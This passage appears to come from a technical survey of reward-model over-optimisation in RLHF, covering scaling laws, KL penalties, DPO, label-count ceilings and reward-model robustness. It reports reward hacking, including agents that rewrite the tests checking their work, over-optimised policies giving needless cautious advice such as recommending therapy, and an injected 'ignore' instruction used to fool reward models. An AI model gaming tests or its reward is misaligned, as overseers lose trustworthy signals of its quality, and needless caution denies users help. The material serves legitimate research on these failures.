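Larger reward models gave better results, and both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could keep $a$ the same for all sizes and let only $b$ fall. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect because it appears in an exponent. In the earlier example, lowering $b$ from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the peak from 0.74 to 0.93 and nearly doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance.

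The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation, although a stronger policy could plausibly find a reward model's errors sooner. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to start with. This is weak evidence about today's much larger models because it covers only two sizes.

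### Why do the gains slow down and then reverse?

Random error in the reward model is enough to explain the slowing. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. The expected quality of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

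If quality and noise both average zero and have variances of 1 and 0.5, expected quality is two-thirds of the proxy score. An answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 4. Expected quality always rises with the proxy score, but more slowly, because high scores come partly from quality and partly from noise.

The noise can matter more as the policy improves, because good answers are often close in quality, which makes $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ smaller and lowers the fraction. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on answers from every stage of their project. It predicted human choices 74 per cent of the time for answers from their earliest models, but only 67 per cent for answers from models that had been through RLHF.

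For quality to fall, the reward model must overrate answers that are actually worse. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt, here called A, B and C. Before training, the policy gives A and B 49 per cent of the time each, and C 2 per cent of the time. Their true quality, meaning the probability that the answer is acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Each answer also has some irrelevant feature that the reward model has learned to like, such as a confident tone, with values of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The proxy gives quality a weight of 0.6 and the irrelevant feature a weight of 0.4:

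$$r_A = 0.6(0.9) + 0.4(0.2) = 0.62$$
$$r_B = 0.6(0.6) + 0.4(0.3) = 0.48$$
$$r_C = 0.6(0.4) + 0.4(1.0) = 0.64$$

The reward model gives the worst answer, C, the highest score, yet it would do very well in testing. On the untrained policy's answers, its scores correlate with true quality at 0.88, and it ranks 92 per cent of pairs of different answers correctly. Its mistakes all involve C, which that policy hardly ever produces.

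The ideal RLHF policy, as before, reweights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.03$, and after dividing everything by C's multiplier to keep the numbers small, the weights are

$$A: 0.49\,e^{-0.02/0.03} = 0.252, \qquad B: 0.49\,e^{-0.16/0.03} = 0.002, \qquad C: 0.02$$

They add up to 0.274, so the new probabilities are 91.8, 0.9 and 7.3 per cent. Average quality is 0.918 × 0.9 + 0.009 × 0.6 + 0.073 × 0.4 = 0.861, up from 0.743 before training. Gans works out the two extremes, and the rows between them come from the same calculation.

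| $\beta$ | A | B | C | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 91.8% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 0.64 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

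At first, training mostly moves probability from B to A, a pair the reward model ranks correctly. Once B has almost disappeared, the only way to raise the proxy reward further is to move probability from A to C. True quality falls by more than half as the proxy reward rises by its last 0.02. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. When the reward model picks from 4 answers, its choice has an average true quality of 0.84, but when it picks from 100, the average is only 0.47, because 87 per cent of sets of 100 contain C.

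Real policies choose among far more than three answers, so the reward model has many more rare ones to overrate. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same process in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, and add that the scores of such unfamiliar answers depend mostly on superficial features. Gao and colleagues think this overrating was the main cause of the decline in their own experiments, and that noise made gold scores rise more slowly than proxy scores from the start.

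They did not expect their formulas to cover policies that deliberately manipulate their reward, because the models they studied were too weak to do this. They warned that the formulas might break down for more capable models. A curve fitted to small models cannot predict when such manipulation will begin. By 2026, the survey by Wang and colleagues listed agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

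### Can a KL penalty prevent the decline?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one did not measurably change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Training settled at a smaller divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Even without a penalty, PPO slows the policy's drift by limiting each update.

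Bai and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.001, so a divergence of 100 nats reduced the policy's reward by only 0.1 points. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, though training may take longer to reach that divergence. Lambert gives no measurement to support this, so Gao and colleagues' result is the better evidence, at least for training runs like theirs.

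Later experiments suggest that how a developer applies the penalty during training also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed penalty with two alternatives. The first weakened the penalty each round, dividing $\beta$ by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third, and so on. The second kept $\beta$ fixed but made the current policy the new reference model at the start of each round. In theory, both alternatives lead to the same policy, because multiplying probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ twice is the same as multiplying them by $e^{2r/\beta}$ once. In practice, weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference model worked better still. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the policy close to the good answers it found in the previous round. If so, the path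 training takes can affect quality, which early stopping alone would not explain.

No version of the KL penalty corrects the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a policy under a KL limit still maximises the wrong score, but over a smaller set of policies. It also cites recent large training runs that succeeded without the penalty. Those runs trained models to reason, and at least one used rule-based rewards, so they are weak evidence about whether the penalty is needed with a learned reward model.

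How much protection the KL penalty gives depends on how large the reward model's rare errors are. Suppose the reference model gives a useless answer one time in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1 per cent of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 10 without improving its other answers, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.15 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward despite the penalty while being no better than the reference model. When errors are light-tailed, so that large ones quickly become very improbable, loosening the penalty improves real quality in the paper's theoretical setting.

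The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors. This makes the most extreme failure less likely, but ordinary failures can still happen. In the example with answers A, B and C, quality falls by more than half from its peak even though no error is large.

### Does quality also fall with human preferences?

Gao and colleagues' gold reward was a model, so their experiment doesn't show how closely training on real human preferences follows the same curve. Bai and colleagues tested this with comparisons from crowdworkers. They split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's answers.

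The two scores agreed closely early in training. In one large run, they separated after about 150,000 training samples, and the reward model used for training gave the higher score. From that point, some of the apparent improvement stopped transferring, though the gap does not show that quality had begun to fall. Lambert puts it more strongly, describing this as the point at which improvements stopped transferring.

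The test could also miss some over-optimisation. Both reward models were trained on preferences from the same pool of crowdworkers, so if those workers tended to prefer longer answers, both models would probably overrate length and their scores would still agree. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such shared errors make the experiment inconclusive. Like Gao and colleagues, they did find that larger reward models were more robust.

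Crowdworkers compared versions of the policy from different points in training. They found large improvements, but these did not match the reward model's predictions.

Many policies from an earlier stage of the same project were clearly over-optimised. They responded to almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest unhappiness. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training comparisons, but their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and they partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness. A single average score can hide both problems, and stopping the run earlier would fix only the over-optimised harmlessness.

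### Does DPO avoid the problem?

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same comparisons but different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ to allow different amounts of drift. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged each model's summaries to be better than those in the dataset.

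For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Models with looser KL limits often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse over the rest. Training had not yet repeated any comparison, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with the win rate in place of the gold reward, fitted these results well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape they found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports a rise and then a fall in the win rate, but it doesn't show which formula is right. GPT-4's verdicts are also a proxy for human judgement, though the models were not trained on them.

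Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant and showed little or no decline with IPO. One likely reason is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy brings the benefits of a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the enormous number of answers that no comparison covers. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in each pair. Suppose there are three possible answers, to which the reference model gives equal probability, and the data contains two comparisons. One annotator preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever the policy makes those two answers equally likely. It could give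 each of them 50 per cent of the time, but the loss would be just as low if it gave each of them 1 per cent of the time and the third answer, which nobody has judged, 98 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested whether training goes wrong in this way using a toy problem with a small network and a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison, while the probability of the compared sequences fell. Training longer on the same data cannot reliably correct this, because the data contains no information about the quality of those other sequences.

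## How far can a model be optimised when comparisons are few?

A set of comparisons covers only a tiny fraction of the answers a policy could give, so the size of the set limits what optimisation can achieve. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not fit a clean rule to the effect. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly like

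$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If $\log M$ is smaller, moving further adds no real quality, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good.

### The model behind the formula

The theory replaces language with a simple selection problem. It assumes a large pool of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a given prompt, each answer is relevant with probability $p$, and the policy must choose a relevant one. The researcher picks the pairs to compare in advance, without knowing the rewards or the prompt. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar set-up to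 study when optimising an imperfect objective ends badly.

The share $p$ is a rough measure of how much a comparison made for one prompt helps with another. If $p = 1$, every compared answer is relevant to every prompt, while if $p = 0.01$, only one in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt. For questions about a single drug, $p$ would probably be higher if the comparisons were all about that drug than if they came from all of medicine. Aouad and colleagues do not estimate $p$ for any real dataset.

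The original policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so its answers average $\mu$. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the trained policy's average exceeds $\mu$. The main theorem is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

### Why the gain has a ceiling

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old policy. Let $f$ be $t$ times an answer's reward above $\mu$, where $t$ is any positive number. Because the old policy ignores rewards, the average of $e^f$ under it is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, a standard property of the normal distribution. This gives

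$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The inequality holds for every $t$, so we can choose the value that minimises the right-hand side, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. Both terms then equal $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$, and their sum is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the limit given in the previous section.

For the data limit, the proof counts answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which at most $2pM$ on average are relevant to a given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Now suppose the policy knew the exact reward of every relevant compared answer. It would choose the best one, or an answer outside the comparisons if all of them were below average. Call its gain $Z$. Since $Z$ is either zero or the gain from one particular answer, $e^{tZ}$ is at most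 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the relevant compared answers, where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. Taking averages,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Since $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ is at least 1, the right-hand side is no larger than $1+2pM$ times that factor. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponential (Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms therefore gives

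$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so its smallest value is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. No policy can exceed either limit, which proves the theorem.

The second half of the proof assumes perfect knowledge of every compared answer, so the upper bound on gains is the same for clean and noisy labels. Real gains will be lower, especially if annotators are unreliable.

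Aouad and colleagues also give a method that gets fairly close to the ceiling. It compares every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals the set's full ranking if the labels are clean. With 1,000 comparisons, the set has 44 answers. At $p = 1$, the best of these averages about 2.2$\sigma$ above the mean, against a ceiling of 3.9$\sigma$. As the number of comparisons grows, the ratio of the ceiling to the method's average falls to about 1.4. But the guarantee applies only when $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4, which takes 8 comparisons at $p = 1$ and 80,000 at $p = 0.01$. It therefore doesn't cover a small expert dataset whose prompts have little in common, though the ceiling still applies.

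### What the ceiling means for an expert dataset

The KL budget that matches a dataset is $K = \log(1+2pM)$, where the two limits are equal. Substituting this into the best-of-n formula gives $n \approx e\,(1+2pM)$. The table includes the size of the medical dataset that 111 physicians helped to build.

| Comparisons ($M$) | Share relevant ($p$) | Matching KL budget (nats) | Equivalent best-of-n | Largest possible gain |
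|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 7.6 | 5,400 | 3.9$\sigma$ |
| 7,034 | 1 | 9.6 | 38,000 | 4.4$\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 1 | 12.2 | 540,000 | 4.9$\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 56 | 2.5$\sigma$ |
| 7,034 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 380 | 3.1$\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 7.6 | 5,400 | 3.9$\sigma$ |

A small expert dataset supports only mild optimisation. With 1,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, sampling more than about 56 answers and choosing the best cannot raise the ceiling. But adding labels brings sharply diminishing returns. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by 27 per cent at $p = 1$ and by 58 per cent at $p = 0.01$. Doubling the physicians' 7,034 examples would raise it by only 4 to 7 per cent.

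Extremely sparse data is an exception. If $2pM$ is well below 1, most prompts have no relevant answer among those compared, and the ceiling is close to $2\sigma\sqrt{pM}$. Quadrupling the number of labels then doubles the ceiling. The first labels in an uncovered specialty can therefore raise the ceiling far more than the same number added to a large collection.

Since only the product $pM$ matters, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 1 helps as much as collecting 100 times as many comparisons. A hospital that wants a model for one narrow task may therefore need far fewer comparisons than a developer trying to cover all of medicine.

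The budgets in the table are too uncertain to use as settings, partly because $p$ is unknown. In addition, the method that ranks 44 answers uses only about 3.8 nats, equivalent to the best of about 120 answers, while the ceiling for the same 1,000 comparisons is 7.6 nats, equivalent to the best of 5,400. The budgets also don't carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A run that stopped at 7.6 nats might have achieved only a small part of the available gain.

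In the theory, optimising beyond the budget wastes effort but does not reduce quality, because the ideal reward model scores each answer at its expected reward given the comparisons. An answer that nobody has compared therefore gets an average score. A real reward model may give such an answer a very high score, and further optimisation can then reduce quality.

### Do trained reward models follow the formula?

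To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots, generated 600 answers to each, and split these into 300 pairs. Each proxy was trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. It then chose among $n$ answers to each of 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any $n$.

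For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in $M$. Across all combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 95 to 99 per cent.

A curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well, although the square-root-of-log curve was significantly better for the two larger proxies trained on clean labels. For the smallest proxy, the $\log M$ curve explained 99.0 per cent of the variation with clean labels and fitted slightly better than the square-root-of-log curve with noisy ones. The two are hard to tell apart because $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole experiment and is almost linear in $\log M$ over that range. They would differ more at larger scales. If both curves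 matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a further hundredfold increase would add 59 per cent of the gain between those two points under the square-root-of-log curve and 74 per cent under the $\log M$ curve. Both imply strongly diminishing returns. Because $a$ and $b$ were free to take any value, the experiment supports the shape of the curve but not the ceilings in the table.

The good fit is surprising because the theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards. But real answers resemble one another, and a reward model can generalise from one to another. The gold scores were not normally distributed either, and had a longer tail of bad answers than good ones for all four prompts the researchers examined.

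Both methods in this experiment selected from the same 8,192 answers produced by the original model, and neither trained a policy. The alternative to best-of-n reweighted those answers by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the ideal result of RLHF. Reinforcement learning can move to answers that the original model would almost never give, where reward models are least reliable, so the peak might come earlier or the fall might be steeper.

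The experiment also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each. Its smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts, and 7,034 comparisons would have covered about 23. Expert datasets usually have one pair for each question, so they cover many more questions with the same number of labels, and the first few thousand expert labels may be more useful than these results suggest.

In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6 per cent of them. This is close to the 36 to 40 per cent of pairs on which users and physicians disagreed in the medical project, but the errors may be of a very different kind. Random draws mostly reverse labels for answers of nearly equal quality, and such errors average out. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30 per cent of labels at random in four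 public datasets, and their reward models kept 79 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy, although their predictions became less confident, moving towards 50 per cent. Neither experiment tested consistent errors, such as a preference for confidently written answers over medically correct ones.

### Is there a minimum number of comparisons?

A ceiling on the gain does not guarantee that a reward model will learn anything useful. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tested barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models did not pass this threshold with many fewer comparisons, though the researchers noted that this contradicted some of their other internal results. The reward models lacked data rather than training steps, since training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while training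 on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

The threshold is probably lower for newer models. Aouad and colleagues' curve fits well from 600 comparisons upwards. *ResponseRank* used real human labels to train a reward model built from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. With at most about 785 comparisons, the reward model predicted 71 to 72 per cent of choices in held-out data from the same collection. Ten times as many comparisons raised this to no more than 74 per cent. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark with different prompts, the same increase raised the score from 30–33 per cent to 51–53 per cent.

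A few hundred labels may therefore be enough for familiar questions but far too few for unfamiliar ones. A specialist team that tests its reward model only on questions like those it trained on could conclude much too early that it has enough data.

However, more data does not always help with unfamiliar questions. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, were often enough, and that adding more sometimes lowered scores on an outside benchmark. In one case, 10,000 examples from a safety dataset did better than 140,000 from a general one. Relevance can matter more than quantity, which fits the role of $p$ in the theory.

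A reward model can also start with knowledge from other comparisons. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models on 15 million preferences from public forums before fine-tuning them on smaller human datasets. The forum training improved results even with 7,000 fine-tuning examples, about the size of the physicians' dataset. The theory leaves out such prior knowledge, so the ceiling it predicts for a given number of expert labels could be too low. But results on subjective preferences did not improve steadily as forum training was scaled up, and forum users may share the misconceptions that expert labels are supposed to correct.

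### Can better-chosen comparisons stretch a small budget?

The theory assumes that all the pairs are fixed in advance. Choosing each pair after seeing earlier labels can find a better answer with the same number of comparisons. For example, if the winner of each comparison is then compared with a new answer, 1,000 error-free comparisons find the best of 1,001 answers. At $p = 1$, that answer averages 3.2$\sigma$ above the mean, compared with 2.2$\sigma$ for the best of the 44 answers that the fixed method can rank.

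Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied pairs that match the best of several answers with one of the others. They recommend choosing from a larger group of answers when labels are scarce, because the two answers then differ more clearly and each label is more informative. However, this produces fewer comparisons between middling answers. It also may not save human experts work, since someone has to read the whole group to find the best answer.

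*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive selection while training a 9-billion-parameter policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers. A reward model with 100 slightly different final sections then predicted the winner of every pair, and the system requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. It updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained with ordinary RLHF on 200,000.

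The paper also projects that a million labels could match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiment. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and also judged the results, and the prompts were general. Even a tenfold reduction in labels would matter a great deal to a hospital paying physicians to provide them. The physicians would also have to work differently, because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, and training would have to wait for them in each round.

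## Why can reward models that test equally well train different models?

Many different reward models can fit the same comparisons and still score other answers differently, including answers the policy starts to write as training changes it.

Suppose that in every comparison the correct answer is the longer one. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $l$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The scores $2c$, $2l$ and $c+l$ all put the preferred answer 2 points above the other, so they give the annotator's choice the same probability, $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, and have the same loss. All three rank every held-out pair of the same kind correctly, so testing on such pairs cannot distinguish them. But if the policy writes a short correct answer and a long wrong one, $2c$ gives the correct answer an 88 per cent chance of winning, $c+l$ gives it 50 per cent, and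 $2l$ gives it 12 per cent.

Researchers call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it produces models that all do well on held-out data resembling the training data but behave differently on other data. The scoring rule a developer ends up with can then depend on details that nobody chose deliberately.

### What happens when only the random seed changes?

One such detail is the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models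 for each task and size.

The reward models scored almost the same in ordinary tests. The largest ones predicted human choices between summaries 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For chatbot answers, the average was 69.2 per cent and the standard deviation was 0.6 points.

The reward models differed much more when used to pick the best of 16 answers. Two reward models from different pre-training runs picked different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. But reward models from other pre-training runs scored the winning answers significantly lower than the reward model that had picked them. Reward models from the same run scored the winners higher than those from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the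 picking model's errors. The gap between runs did not disappear in larger models.

Every 2,000 steps of RLHF training, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pre-training runs. Agreement on the original policy's answers therefore overstates agreement on the trained policy's answers.

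Eisenstein and colleagues give another reason to doubt the earlier test by Bai and colleagues, who trained a policy against one reward model and checked it with another. Both reward models started from the same pre-training, so the test may have understated reward hacking.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar experiment with ten reward models built from one version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. All ten learned from the same data, but they gave different scores to identical answers. Differences in raw scores are weaker evidence of disagreement than differences in which answer the models prefer, because the scores have no natural zero.

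### How much does the base model matter?

Changing the base model can produce systematic differences between reward models, whereas changing the seed produces unpredictable ones. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, six built from Meta's Llama models and four from Gemma. They chose the ten from the ranking of RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs with one answer in each pair known to be better.

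The researchers had each reward model score many one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". The other covers communion, meaning relationships with other people, with words such as "love" and "friends".

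Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. The effect was moderate in size and held across 54 versions of the prompts. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so it favoured agency only relative to Gemma-based models. An earlier study examined two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

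Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma language models assigned to each word, so the difference existed before any reward model was trained.

To test how much preference data would remove the bias, the researchers trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. The researchers also trained pairs of reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data reduced the gap, and offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

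That number is not a general threshold. Reward models built from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, had an even stronger bias towards communion, and the gap between them and the Llama-based ones remained even with the most data. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may also have preserved its biases.

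One-word answers to vague questions are unlike what most people ask of an assistant, and Christian and colleagues measured scores without training policies on them. Ordinary preference data also contains little evidence about whether love is better than freedom. The results fit the explanation that the base model's tendencies have the most influence where the comparisons provide the least information.

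The base model also affects how a reward model scores text from different language models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models rank the answers. Reward models ranked text from their own base model, or a closely related one, slightly higher than other reward models did.

### Does wording change the ranking?

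A reward model that has learned what makes an answer good should keep the same ranking when only the wording changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten leading reward models by altering RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should preserve either their meaning or the correct ranking. Nine of the alterations were controlled changes made with fixed templates, ten imitated natural noise such as typos and paraphrases, and nine targeted mathematics, code or safety questions. Three of the ten reward models were language models that choose between two answers in a prompt.

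With every change weighted equally, accuracy fell by an average of roughly 9 percentage points for the controlled and natural changes and 19 points for the targeted ones. The effect varied widely between individual changes, as the examples in the table show. Negative numbers in the table mean that accuracy rose.

| Type | Change | Average drop (points) | Range across the ten reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
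| Controlled | Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answer | 0 | −4 to 2 |
| Controlled | Preferred answer pasted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 17 | 3 to 43 |
| Natural | One word deleted from the prompt and one from each answer | 2 | −1 to 4 |
| Natural | Typos using neighbouring keys in 30 per cent of words | 5 | −6 to 17 |
| Targeted | Formats of the two final answers swapped in mathematics | 10 | −1 to 23 |
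| Targeted | Correct code labelled "bad" and faulty code labelled "good" on every line | 59 | 35 to 86 |

Paraphrasing lowered most of the reward models' test scores by 8 to 16 points. Replacing letters with characters that look the same but have different computer codes lowered most of the scores by at least 20 points.

The mathematics result shows how a benchmark can miss this kind of weakness. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading, so a reward model can score well by recognising the format. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter reward model fell from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent. Others lost less, and one gained a point, so reward models with similar original scores relied on the format to very different degrees.

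Some of the changes are deliberately misleading, and a policy may never produce similar ones. A comment calling correct code "bad" might reasonably lower a reviewer's opinion of its style. Typos and paraphrases are more realistic, and their effects were usually smaller. But even small shifts in accuracy affected which reward model looked best. Of the seven reward models that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes.

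Accuracy also does not capture changes in score that leave the ranking intact. Some alterations changed the scores a lot but reversed the ranking of few pairs, which Wu and colleagues suggest could make reinforcement learning unstable. They reduced the drops in accuracy by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores.

### Can an accurate reward model still train a policy badly?

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still teach a policy very slowly, because accuracy ignores the distance between scores. Consider a policy that gives answer A with probability $p$ and a worse answer B the rest of the time. Training adjusts a number $\theta$, where $p = \sigma(\theta)$. If the scores are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the average reward is $p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is

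$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

The slope sets the size of each training step. The reward variance is similar, but squares the difference between the scores:

$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)^2$$

The table compares two reward models when the policy starts by giving A and B equally often. Each step moves $\theta$ by 0.1 times the slope, with no KL penalty.

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1.00 | 0.51 |
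| Score of B | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance at the start | 0.25 | 0.000025 |
| Slope at the start | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Steps until the policy gives A 90% of the time | About 130 | About 13,000 |

With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would give A only 52.5 per cent of the time under the second reward model, compared with almost 100 per cent under the first.

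Multiplying the second reward model's scores by 100 would solve the problem here. Standard GRPO does something similar by dividing by the spread of scores within each group of answers, although this also magnifies differences that are only noise. Multiplying every score by the same number helps less when a reward model separates some answers widely but not the ones the policy usually gives. If it scores gibberish −1, A 0.51 and B 0.50, its scores look well spread out, but a policy that never writes gibberish gets almost no signal.

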